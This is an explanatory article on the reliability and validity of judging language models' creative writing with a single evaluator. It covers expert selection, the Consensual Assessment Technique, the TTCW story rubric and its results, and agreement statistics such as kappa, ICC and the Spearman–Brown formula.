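# Relying on a single evaluator to judge creative writing by language models

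## What is a single-evaluator judgement of AI writing?

In a single-evaluator judgement of AI writing, one person reads creative text from a language model and gives an opinion of it, and nobody else judges the same text. The opinion may be a paragraph of impressions, a line-by-line close reading of a poem, or a set of scores. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces new text (the output) in reply to a written request (the prompt). Creative outputs include stories, poems, jokes, imitations of an author's style and lists of ideas.

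In a hypothetical case, the editor of a small fiction magazine wants to know which of two models, A and B, writes better short stories. She gives both models the same ten prompts, reads the twenty stories over a weekend, and prefers A's story in seven of the ten pairs. She then writes a page of reasons, saying that A's endings surprised her and that B kept explaining what its characters felt.

How much weight the editor's judgements deserve depends partly on their reliability, meaning how far a result would repeat with another judge or on another occasion. If she reread the stories a month later and chose A only five times, or if a colleague chose B eight times, her seven out of ten would have low reliability. It also depends on validity, which is how far a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. She could choose the same seven stories at every reading and still be measuring how well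 they suit her magazine rather than how good they are.

The editor's choices can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise varies from one judgement to the next and averages out over many judgements. For example, she may be tired on Sunday evening, or a story may seem better after a very bad one. Bias shifts her judgements in the same direction each time. If she dislikes present-tense narration and B writes mostly in the present tense, B will be at a disadvantage however many prompts are used. A reader cannot tell from the score of seven to three whether the stories, noise or bias produced it.

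The editor is an expert judge, someone with training or professional standing in the form judged. Lay readers, often recruited online, have no such training. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places, so an "expert" can be a published novelist or a student who writes. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), the experts were two graduate students of psychology with creative writing experience. They scored 431 stories, each of which also received five lay ratings. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, asked for at least five years of professional experience in the relevant field.

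### Why creative work invites one reader

Anyone can check a sum against the right result or run code to see whether it works, but a story has no correct answer to check against. Researchers long relied on word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. This makes some sense for translation, where two good versions of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but two good stories from one prompt may have almost no phrases in common. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (Yang and Jin, 2024), a survey of story evaluation, reports that such metrics correlate poorly with human judgements. It also lists character development, interestingness, empathy and surprise as the qualities that depend most on personal preference, and these are much of what an editor reads for.

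There is also no agreed scale to replace the metrics. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) advises against pursuing one general benchmark of "narrative quality" and recommends separate measures for individual attributes of a narrative.

Somebody has to read the stories being judged, which takes time and money. For *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well language models compose texts, the researchers hired 36 people with training in writing and paid $10 for every nine pieces scored. Hiring one knowledgeable reader is the cheapest way to get an informed judgement. That reader can also give specific criticism. Developers can learn what to work on from a remark that their model over-explains its characters' feelings, but not from a score of three out of ten.

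### Where the practice occurs

Researchers sometimes judge the writing in their own studies. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, surveyed papers from computational linguistics conferences and found authors among the judges in 13% of those that described their judges. Because authors have a stake in the result, blind rating, in which the judge does not know which system wrote which text, offers some protection against bias. But if an author is the only judge, the human evaluation still depends on one person's standards.

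Laboratories publish impressions of their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's tests and behaviour, includes a section of anecdotes. Staff write that the company's earlier Opus models mostly recycled puns from the internet, whereas the new model makes "decent and seemingly novel ones". One of their three examples is "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." They also reprint favourite replies from an internal chat channel, including two short stories. They don't give scores, the number of judges, or the puns that failed. The anecdotes are good evidence that the model can produce a decent pun, but almost no evidence of how often it does. Most readers could not try the model themselves, because Anthropic had given it only to a limited set of partners.

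Writers also review models. In a 2026 post that mostly praises Claude Fable's work on his computer code, the novelist Robin Sloan judged that the model cannot match his prose style. He may be the best judge of that. He adds that such models probably cannot match a whole human style, but one writer's trials are far too little evidence for a claim that broad.

### One story, opposite verdicts

In March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a story by an unreleased model on X. The prompt was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. Altman wrote that this was the first time he had been "really struck" by AI writing, a remark Stefan Iversen read out on the podcast Project Narrative (2025).

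Within days, established writers had reached opposite conclusions about OpenAI's short story. The novelist Jeanette Winterson (2025) praised it in her Guardian article *A writer's viewpoint OpenAI's short story is beautiful*. According to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*, she found the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding" to be "beautiful and moving". The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) collected responses that other novelists had given the Guardian. Kamila Shamsie would have been excited to receive the story from a master's student, and by the third sentence she had stopped examining it and was simply enjoying it. Tracy Chevalier thought that a request for metafiction was bound to produce "self-referential navel gazing". Nick Harkaway saw an "elegant emptiness" in the story. David Baddiel thought much of it was "sound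 without sense" but found the whole "genuinely clever".

These writers disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Shamsie compared the story with student work, while Chevalier objected to the prompt. Harkaway objected that there was no mind behind the sentences, a problem that revising them could not fix. The critic who reviewed the story for ArtReview acknowledged using a personal criterion, that good writing involves some "intentional dialogue with a writer's influences and references". This criterion also concerns the writer as well as the text. Someone who read only Winterson's response, or only Chevalier's, would have seen a confident verdict from an accomplished novelist without learning that another had reached the opposite one.

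All of them also knew that a machine had written the story. *MFA vs. LLM*, a sceptical essay in the newsletter Counter Craft, argues that nobody would have cared about the piece had it appeared in a literary magazine under a human pen name, and that people project their existing biases onto AI outputs. The essayist admits to doing this too. A blind reading could have tested the argument, but it could not have shown how well the model usually writes, because the dispute concerned a single story that the company's chief executive had chosen to show. The prompt was also a narrow test. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to model developers, published its own reading of several models' answers to the same prompt and warned that such a short prompt leaves models to fall back on common paths.

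### Three arrangements under one name

"Single evaluator" can describe three different set-ups, and they fail in different ways.

The simplest form is one judge for the whole study, as with the editor. The editor holds all twenty stories to the same standard, so neither model can benefit from a more lenient reader. But the editor's tastes also affect every judgement, and there are no other judges' choices to compare against to reveal them.

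Another set-up has many judges but only one per text. Suppose the magazine has ten readers and each takes a share of the stories. If a lenient reader gives 7 to a story that a strict reader would give 5, one model can lead another by two points just because its story went to the lenient reader. Giving both stories of a pair to the same reader removes this error. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) did so with 30 pairs of texts. One reviewer read each pair, in random order and without knowing which model wrote what, and chose on a five-step scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better". The study then compared these choices with those of an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to score or compare texts. The reviewers and the LLM judge picked the same direction in 63.3% of pairs on whether the texts obeyed the instructions,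 but in only 40.0% on creative quality. On creative quality the kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.078. The LLM judge may be poor at judging creative quality, but a second human might also have disagreed with the first nearly as often, and a study with one reviewer per pair can't show whether that is so.

In *RAVEL*, too, one expert scored all nine texts written to the same instruction, which kept the standard constant within the set. A second expert also scored each text, so the researchers could measure how closely the two agreed (a kappa of 0.71) and average their scores.

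A study can have many evaluators even if only a few of them read each text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 441 ratings from 115 people, fewer than four per person on average. The average text received 2.21 ratings, so only one person may have rated some of the texts.

In the remaining set-up, one judge has the last word. The editor and her deputy both read every story, and the editor decides where they differ. At least they notice the disagreement, so the researchers can publish it. If the researchers publish only the final verdicts, readers can't see that one person decided the contested stories, where a second opinion matters most. *RAVEL* used a milder form of this, asking five experts to re-check all the scores before releasing the data. It chose the five who had agreed most with the other judges, which is a sensible guard against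 carelessness but probably also favours the team's majority taste.

### How many judges studies use

*Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) examines how people judge natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by computer. It covers 23 papers from the 2020 proceedings of two conferences. In each paper, people assessed creative or open-ended output, such as poems, puns, rap lyrics and game quests, from systems much weaker than today's. None relied on a single judge. Three papers used two judges and six used three, either in total or for each text. The largest group had 154 judges. Most judges were lay readers, and the three papers that used only experts had four, three and two of them. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar attribute these small numbers to the difficulty of recruiting experts.

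The survey by Mei and colleagues is recent and much larger. It covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long model outputs of every kind. Only 13 of the papers concerned story generation, so the results are a rough guide to fiction.

| What Mei and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers that give the number of judges | 77% |
| Median number of judges, where given | 3 |
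| Papers with three judges, where given | 32% |
| Papers with two judges, where given | 20% |
| Papers that report agreement between judges | 46% |
| The same, among papers with more than one judge | 51% |

Three judges was the most common number, followed by two. Studies with a single judge make up at most a fifth of those that gave a figure, though the 23% that gave none could include more single-judge studies. About half of the papers with several judges don't report whether those judges agreed, so readers lose much of the benefit of having more than one. Only 82 papers explained how disagreements were resolved. Most of these used a majority vote, an average score or discussion, and four used one judge's answer.

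The median of three is the number of judges in a study, which can be higher than the number who read each text. Mei and colleagues' own procedure is an example. Five people coded the 284 papers. After several weeks of training, in which they reached 73% agreement, each coder took a separate batch, and one of the lead authors re-checked 105 of the papers that others had coded. Many of the papers therefore had a single reader, even though there were five coders.

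## How does an expert assess a creative text?

An expert's verdict on a model's writing depends on decisions made before and after the reading. Somebody has to choose the prompts and outputs, hide who wrote each output, set the criteria, read the texts, record a verdict, give reasons and analyse the results. In a published study, several people usually share these jobs and describe how they did them. The magazine editor who compares models A and B does them all herself, and anyone who sees only her result of seven to three has to trust her on every decision.

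### From prompt to result

The editor starts by choosing the prompts. Ten requests for quiet domestic stories might suit A, and ten requests for heists might suit B. A model also tends to write a different story each time it gets the same prompt, so she must decide whether to keep the first story or ask several times and keep the best. Nobody can tell from the twenty stories whether she threw others away. Researchers can remove this doubt by publishing a selection rule. *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004) uses 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. The researchers took no more than one piece from any student and no more than four from any classroom.

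Next she has to hide which model wrote each story. If she prompted the models herself, she has already seen this, and she needs a colleague to remove the names and shuffle the pages. Her own assurance that the names made no difference is weak evidence. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes an experiment in which undergraduates rated paper collages by children and adults. One group learned the artists' real ages, another received false ages and a third received none. Both groups that received ages gave higher creativity ratings than the third. Yet only six of the 33 judges polled said they had considered age, and two more said they had fought the tendency to do so.

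An expert may write down her criteria before she reads, or she may discover them while reading, in which case they can shift to fit a story she already likes. The instruction to rate how "creative" a text is has no fixed meaning either. In *A scattered CAT*, a critical review of creativity ratings, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) found that some researchers tell judges to ignore technical skill, others ask for a separate score for it, and others collect only a single creativity score. When a lone judge gives a story 7 for creativity, readers of the score can't tell how much of it is for technical skill.

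They also can't see how the editor read the stories. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten published poets rated 205 very short science-fiction poems by college students. They were told to read all the poems twice, sorting them into low, medium and high on the first reading and scoring them from 1 to 6 on the second. The editor may have read the first story twice and skimmed the twentieth. Cseh and Jeffries knew of no study that had tested how many works a judge can hold in mind and compare, although in one data set each judge seems to have rated 3,564 responses.

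Recording the verdict involves choosing a scale. Cseh and Jeffries found scales ranging from three points to ten, often with little or no justification. The scores also need a defined meaning. Kaufman and colleagues asked for roughly equal numbers of poems at each of their six levels, so a 6 meant that a poem was among the best sixth of the set, not necessarily that it was good. If a lone judge's scores aren't defined, a 6 could mean either.

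An evaluator's reasons are easier to check than scores. If an editor comparing two stories writes that one keeps explaining what its characters feel, anyone with the story can look for those explanations. But they can't tell whether this fault decided her choice or whether she noticed it afterwards, when she had to give a reason.

In the analysis, the expert turns her notes into a result. If model B misread a prompt and wrote an essay, she can count the pair as a win for model A or leave it out, and she knows which option helps the model she prefers. Kaufman and colleagues excluded any judge who had rated fewer than three-quarters of the poems, which removed four of the student judges they had recruited for comparison with the poets. Readers can apply such a rule themselves and see whether the result changes.

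### The Consensual Assessment Technique

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published a procedure that settles several of these matters in advance and does not depend on any one judge. In this procedure, the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), experts rate a set of works separately and the researcher pools their ratings. Amabile's definition, which Cseh and Jeffries quote, is that a product is creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". Hennessey and colleagues, one of whom is Amabile, give the rules:

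- Judges know the domain, and their experience of it is roughly equal.
- They work independently. They do not confer, and researchers do not train them to agree, because agreement that came from training would tell nobody anything about the works.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order. If everyone read them in the same order and tired towards the end, the last works would get low scores from all the judges, and this would look like agreement.
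- They rate the works against each other and not against an absolute standard. Beside the greatest poems ever written, nearly all student poems would get the lowest score.
- They use their own sense of what is creative, without a definition from the researcher.

When researchers apply the technique to a new kind of task, they also collect ratings of technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. If these rise and fall exactly with the creativity ratings, the judges may be calling a work creative just because they like it. The researchers then calculate how closely the judges agree, and average the ratings only if this reliability is high enough, usually 0.70 or more.

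The technique has judges apply their own standards of creativity. In instructions that Baer and colleagues reprint from an earlier study, Baer told judges that they did not need to define creativity or defend their choices, and asked them to use their "mysterious expert sense". The reasoning is that experts absorb the standards of their field over years of practice and can apply them without being able to spell them out. A researcher's definition would replace those standards with the researcher's own. The technique also resembles how people judge creative work outside the laboratory, where prize juries and editors rarely use scoring sheets.

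### What one expert loses

The claim that these ratings are valid depends on the judges being experts and on their agreeing with each other. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, argue that the most valid judgement of creativity in a field at a given time is the collective opinion of its recognised experts. If those experts reached different conclusions, "one could not know whose judgments to trust". Agreement without expertise would be reliable but worthless, as in Kaufman and Baer's imagined crowd of non-experts who agree that *Twilight* is the best film of the millennium.

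Hennessey and colleagues define agreement between appropriate judges as equivalent to construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Kaufman and colleagues are more cautious, noting that expert judges may misunderstand the instructions, use inappropriate standards or have a biased agenda. Their position is more convincing, because judges may agree as a result of a shared prejudice, and defining agreement as validity does not rule that out.

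A single expert who follows every other rule of the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) still cannot show agreement between raters. The technique's standards are unstated, so its effectiveness can be judged only by how far raters agree, as Zedelius, Mills and Schooler (2018) note in *Beyond subjective judgments*. Hennessey and colleagues similarly object that most research on creativity at work relies on ratings by one supervisor and so violates "a central tenet of the CAT".

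Kaufman and Baer describe a study of children's musical compositions in which the judges included three composers, three kinds of music teacher and a group of music theorists. The teachers agreed with each other and with the theorists, but the composers did not agree among themselves, and the researcher could not use their ratings. Any one of the composers would have seemed an excellent sole judge, and with only that composer's scores, the researcher would have had no sign of a problem.

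A lone expert may still be right. Kaufman and Baer accept that experts can fail to recognise work that changes the rules of their field, so a dissenter may see something that a panel would miss. But a single set of ratings doesn't give other people a way to tell a perceptive dissenter from an eccentric one.

### A rubric as the alternative

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with a scale for each. Unlike in the CAT, the researcher decides in advance what the judge should look for. Zedelius and colleagues had judges score students' short stories on image (how vividly the writing evokes sights, sounds and feelings), voice (how distinctive the style is) and originality (how far the plot differs from familiar ones). The judges had trouble understanding the criteria at first, so the researchers reworded them. The researchers also dropped a fourth criterion, characterisation, because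 the stories were too short for it.

When a lone judge uses a rubric, readers can inspect the criteria and object to them, which they can't do when the judge relies on unexplained expert intuition. However, they still can't check how strictly the judge applied each criterion.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), a rubric for short stories, and tests it on writing by language models. The rubric takes its four dimensions from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, an older set of tests with tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object. In the older tests, fluency is the number of ideas a person produces, flexibility is their variety, originality is their rarity and elaboration is their detail. A finished story has no count of ideas, so the dimensions had to change meaning. Fluency in the TTCW covers pacing,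 coherence and the ending, which concern craft more than quantity. Evidence that the older tests are valid therefore does not carry over to the TTCW.

The tests came from eight people who write or teach fiction: two professors, a lecturer, three students on Master of Fine Arts (MFA) courses, a novelist for young adults and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to suggest up to five measures per dimension, and then revised them while referring to a story from The New Yorker. They produced 126 measures. Three of the researchers sorted these into 14 groups, with advice from a novelist and a professor of creative writing, and picked the best-worded measure in each group. If a chosen measure was not already a yes-or-no question, they used the model GPT-4 to turn it into one. GPT-4 also drafted an explanation of each question, which three experts corrected.

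Several experts independently suggested some of the measures. For example, six of the eight proposed something about character development. But the tests on the ending and on emotional balance both came from one person, the lecturer. So a rubric can also contain an individual's taste, although here it is published and others can dispute it.

### The 48 stories

Chakrabarty and colleagues then recruited ten new experts to try the tests on 48 stories. Twelve were New Yorker stories by professional authors, including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. The other 36 were written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, working from one-sentence plot summaries of the New Yorker stories. The models' drafts were often too short, so the researchers had them expand each draft until it was within 200 words of the original.

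An expert received the four stories on one plot in shuffled order, without names, and was not told that a human had written one and language models the other three. After reading each story, the expert answered all 14 questions and wrote a short justification for each answer. After the fourth story, the expert ranked the set and guessed who had written each one. The task took two to two and a half hours and paid $80. Three experts assessed every story, giving 2,016 answers in total.

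The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for each test, with the lowest and highest of the three models, and the kappa for agreement between experts.

| Dimension | Test | New Yorker (%) | Models (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Coherence | 91.7 | 22.2–55.6 | 0.27 |
| Fluency | Pacing | 94.4 | 8.3–61.1 | 0.39 |
| Fluency | Balance of scene and summary | 91.7 | 8.3–58.3 | 0.27 |
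| Fluency | Language and literary devices | 88.9 | 5.6–36.1 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | Ending | 91.7 | 8.3–33.3 | 0.48 |
| Flexibility | Balance of inner and outer life | 91.7 | 16.7–36.1 | 0.32 |
| Flexibility | Range of perspectives | 72.2 | 8.3–19.4 | 0.44 |
| Flexibility | Surprising but fitting turns | 88.9 | 11.1–30.6 | 0.39 |
| Originality | Theme and content | 75.0 | 0–19.4 | 0.66 |
| Originality | Freedom from cliché | 91.7 | 2.8–44.4 | 0.40 |
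| Originality | Form | 63.9 | 0–8.3 | 0.41 |
| Elaboration | Believable setting | 94.4 | 16.7–58.3 | 0.33 |
| Elaboration | Character development | 61.1 | 8.3–16.7 | 0.31 |
| Elaboration | Subtext | 88.9 | 2.8–11.1 | 0.66 |
| All | Average | 84.7 | 8.7–30.0 | 0.41 |

The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. GPT-3.5's stories passed 9%, GPT-4's 28% and Claude 1.3's 30%. The experts ranked the New Yorker story first in 32 of 36 sets. The three models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results don't show what models could write in late 2026.

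The comparison was also hard for the models. Stories from The New Yorker are near the top of published fiction, and the study included no amateur writing, so the 84.7% doesn't represent human writing in general. The professional authors had chosen their own plots, while the models worked from a sentence describing someone else's. Repeated expansion may also have padded the models' stories, and one expert complained of stories that fell into a repetitive pattern.

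Removing the names did not completely hide who wrote the stories. The experts attributed more than 80% of the stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to AI, and one expert began to recognise two of the models from one set to the next. The experts guessed the authorship at the end of each set, but one who suspected a machine on the first page may have answered the 14 questions more harshly. Chakrabarty and colleagues think that the experts recognised the models by their weak endings, empty metaphors and lack of subtext. If so, the same flaws led to both the low scores and the guesses, but the study's design can't distinguish this from prejudice against AI writing.

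### Why the totals agree better than the tests

On single tests the experts' agreement was moderate, with a mean kappa of 0.41. The numbers of tests that they passed each story on, from 0 to 14, correlated at 0.69. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one expert's totals rose and fell exactly in line with another's.)

Part of the explanation is that disagreements cancel out. If one expert passes a story on pacing and fails it on the ending, another does the reverse, and they agree on the other 12 questions, their totals are identical. An expert's uncertainty about any one question also matters less because each question contributes only a fourteenth of the score.

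The mix of stories also raised the correlation between experts' totals. New Yorker stories passed about 12 tests and GPT-3.5's about one, so the totals of two experts who noticed only this gap would correlate well. Baer and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the unusually high agreement in their study, which covered pupils of very different ability. Among 48 stories of nearly equal quality, the correlation would probably be lower. The two statistics also treat leniency differently. If one expert always passed two more tests than another, their totals would correlate perfectly, but the extra passes would count as disagreements in kappa.

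The total is therefore a better basis for ranking stories than any single answer is for diagnosing their problems. If the editor used the TTCW by herself, her total for a story would be more reliable than her verdict on its coherence, on which the experts' kappa was only 0.27. Even so, a correlation of 0.69 means that one expert's totals explain slightly less than half of the variation in another's.

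Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend having one expert answer all 14 questions about a story rather than dividing the questions among several experts. This doesn't imply that one expert is enough. Their experiment also didn't compare the two arrangements directly, since every expert answered every question.

They also acknowledge that the tests reflect a Western, literary idea of fiction. A story told from a single viewpoint can lose a point for lacking a range of perspectives, and one that uses a traditional form skilfully can still lose a point for lacking originality of form. Two of the ten experts thought a test of voice and diction was missing.

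### Ratings, tests and comparisons

Judges can rate a text, answer yes-or-no questions about it, or choose between two texts, and each task requires something different of them.

A judge who gives ratings must apply the scale consistently, so that a 4 means the same for the last text as for the first. More points on the scale allow finer distinctions but give judges more ways to differ. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* (Kershaw, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers shortened a scale for the originality of engineering designs from 11 points to three. Judges then gave the same score 68% of the time, up from 20%, but the average correlation between them fell from 0.35 to 0.21. They matched more often because they had fewer scores to choose from, and they were no better at putting the designs in the same order.

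An expert has to set a threshold to answer a yes-or-no test. To judge whether an ending feels "natural and earned", the expert must decide how natural and earned it has to be to pass. A barely adequate ending and a superb one then both pass. Answers are likely to be least stable for stories close to the threshold, where an expert in a slightly stricter mood would say no instead of yes.

In a pairwise comparison, the editor only has to say which of two stories is better, so she needs no scale or threshold. She must still weigh, for example, one story's ending against the other's dialogue. Her choice doesn't show whether the margin was wide or whether either story was good. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of stories. Twenty stories form 190 pairs, and she judged only the ten in which both stories shared a prompt.

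### Who counts as an expert?

Kaufman and Baer cite research suggesting that people need about ten years in a field before they make a substantial contribution to it. They reserve "expert" for those with recognised standing, such as an artist whose work has hung in galleries. Someone with training but no such standing, such as an MFA student in art, is a "quasi-expert". Other researchers use the word more loosely:

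- The ten poets in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had all published in respected places, and several had written books.
- The 13 experts of Baer and colleagues were five writers or editors, four teachers of creative writing and four psychologists who study creativity. All had experience of judging eighth-graders' writing.
- The ten who applied the TTCW were four university teachers of writing, two literary agents and four writers with MFA degrees, the youngest of them 24.
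- The experts in the 2024 study of human and model stories were two graduate students.

Using the term "expert" more loosely is sometimes harmless. Kershaw and colleagues describe research where professional writers' ratings of short stories correlated highly with those of a mixed group of English teachers, advanced students and creativity researchers. For mousetrap designs, however, first-year engineering students were not an adequate substitute for professional engineers. The form of writing also matters. Kaufman and Baer report that the average ratings of about a hundred college students correlated at 0.71 with experts' ratings of short stories, but at only 0.22 with poets' ratings of poems. Using a poorly qualified judge is therefore riskier when evaluating a model's poems than when evaluating its stories.

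Standing in the field is not enough either. Kaufman and Baer doubt that a Pulitzer Prize jury would be ideal for poems by fourth-graders, or that an authority on haiku would be the best judge of sonnets. Hennessey and colleagues now put less weight on the word "expert" and ask that judges know the domain and have at least as much expertise as the people who made the works. This rule is hard to apply to a language model, which has no career to compare with a judge's and may produce a sonnet, a heist story and a stand-up routine within a minute. The editor's years at a fiction magazine probably qualify her well to judge the heist story, but they are little help with the sonnet or the stand-up routine.

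The label "expert" also matters more when there is only one judge. On a panel of 13, an expert with unsuitable experience supplies a thirteenth of the average score, but a sole judge supplies the entire result. Readers therefore need to know what a sole judge has published, taught or edited, and in which form.

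## How is agreement between judges measured?

Suppose the magazine editor's deputy reads the same ten pairs of stories and, like her, prefers model A's story in seven. Their totals match, but they could agree on all ten pairs or on as few as four. Measuring their agreement requires comparing their choices pair by pair, which is possible only because both read the same texts.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

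Percentage agreement is the share of texts on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it makes careless judges look more reliable than they are, because two people who toss a coin for every story will still agree on about half of them.

Kappa corrects for this. In the terms of *Beyond kappa*, a paper on diagnostic agreement, the observed agreement is how often two judges' verdicts match. The expected agreement is how often they would match by chance, if each judge kept the same pass rate but their verdicts were unrelated. Then:

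kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two judges each pass half of 100 stories on a yes-or-no test, and they give the same answer on 70. By chance, both would pass a story with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would fail it with probability 0.25. The expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Suppose instead that the stories are weaker, so each judge passes only a tenth of them, and the judges agree on 90% of the stories. By chance, both would pass a story with probability 0.01 and both would fail it with probability 0.81. The expected agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

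| | Each judge passes half | Each judge passes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the story | 35 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 35 | 85 |
| Only one passes it | 30 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 70% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Percentage agreement rises by 20 points, but kappa hardly changes. Nearly all of the extra agreement comes from stories that both judges failed. Of the ten stories that one judge passed, the other passed only five, so the judges agree poorly about which stories are good.

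When almost every text gets the same answer, kappa can fall close to zero even though the judges rarely disagree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individual patients or whole communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, which estimates chance agreement differently and came to 0.88 on the same data. For the 100 weaker stories above, AC1 would also be 0.88, twice the kappa.

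AC1 is not clearly the better choice, however. One of the three evaluators put all 57 trials in the same category, so the data hardly show whether that person could recognise the other category. A low kappa is a fair warning of this problem, which a high AC1 hides. The same problem can arise when a weak model's stories fail nearly every test. If researchers publish the counts with the coefficient, readers can see where the agreement comes from.

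### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches alike, so scores of 4 and 5 count as the same disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the gap into account. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Alpha works with any number of judges, even when some scores are missing.

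The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides up the variation in the scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as a ratio:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. When judges score stories, some of the variance comes from real differences between the stories, and the rest, which is unwanted, comes from the judges. An intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.5 means that more of the variance comes from the judges than from the stories.

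As with the TTCW totals, the ICC is higher when the texts vary more in quality. If the judges' errors have a variance of 1 and the stories' quality has a variance of 4, the ICC is 4 / 5 = 0.80. If the same judges read stories that are all fairly good, with a variance in quality of only 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33.

### Same order, different levels

Suppose the editor scores five stories 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and her deputy scores the same stories 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their percentage agreement is zero because they never give a story the same score, but they rank the stories in the same order, with the same gaps between scores.

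Consistency is agreement on the order and spacing of texts, whatever the level of the scores. Absolute agreement also requires the levels to match. The consistency ICC for the editor and her deputy is 1, the maximum, but their absolute-agreement ICC is 0.56 because it counts the deputy's strictness as unwanted variance. Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to report both versions when they differ, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign that some judges are systematically stricter than others.

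Whether judges need consistency or absolute agreement depends on how people will use the scores. If the editor and her deputy both score every story and only want to rank them, consistency is enough. If the magazine accepts every story that scores 7 or more, they need absolute agreement, because the editor would accept three of the five stories and her deputy only one.

### A panel's coefficient describes its average

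Each of these measures of agreement can describe one judge's scores or a panel's average score. The panel's figure is always higher when the judges agree at all, and readers can easily mistake it for the figure for a single judge.

Much of the confusion comes from Cronbach's alpha, which creativity researchers often report and which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha despite the shared name. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) points out that Cronbach's alpha is the same as the consistency ICC for a panel's average. It ignores differences in how strict judges are, and it rises as researchers add judges, even if the judges agree no better than before. If the scores of any two judges correlate at 0.10, a panel of 80 will have an alpha of 0.90.

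In one task, Kramer and colleagues had ten students rate how much strangers in photographs resembled the students' own mothers or fathers, so the students had almost no reason to agree. The ratings of two students correlated at 0.08 on average, but Cronbach's alpha for the ten was 0.48. Alpha rises with the number of raters, so adding a few dozen more students would have brought it to a level usually considered acceptable, even if the average correlation stayed the same.

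The Spearman–Brown formula, published independently by Charles Spearman and William Brown in 1910, connects the two kinds of figure. If r is the reliability of one judge and R_k is the reliability of the average of k judges, then:

R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The derivation treats each judge's score as the sum of a part that all judges share and a part peculiar to that judge. For a single judge, the shared part makes up a proportion r of the variance and the peculiar part makes up 1 − r. Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the shared part unchanged, but the peculiar parts partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to (1 − r) / k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r) / k), which simplifies to the formula above. This assumes that the judges are equally reliable and that their errors are independent.

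Readers of a published study usually need to go the other way, from the panel's figure to a single judge:

r = R_k / (k − (k − 1) R_k)

The formula works well in practice. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) tested it on a standard set of 353 word pairs, each rated by 13 people for similarity of meaning. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. Wong and Paritosh then collected two new sets of 13 ratings for every pair and compared the averages from the two sets. The formula predicted the results closely, even when they applied it to only two ratings per pair.

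Wong and Paritosh found that researchers in language technology often use averaged ratings but report only the reliability of individual ones, which makes their data look less reliable than they are. This is the opposite of the mistake that worries Kramer and colleagues. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures. A 2026 study of chatbots' answers about back surgery, *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, reports both. For the quality of the answers, the ICC was 0.52 for one rater and 0.77 for the average of three. For their relevance, it was 0.15 and 0.35, and the study says its comparisons of relevance should be treated as provisional.

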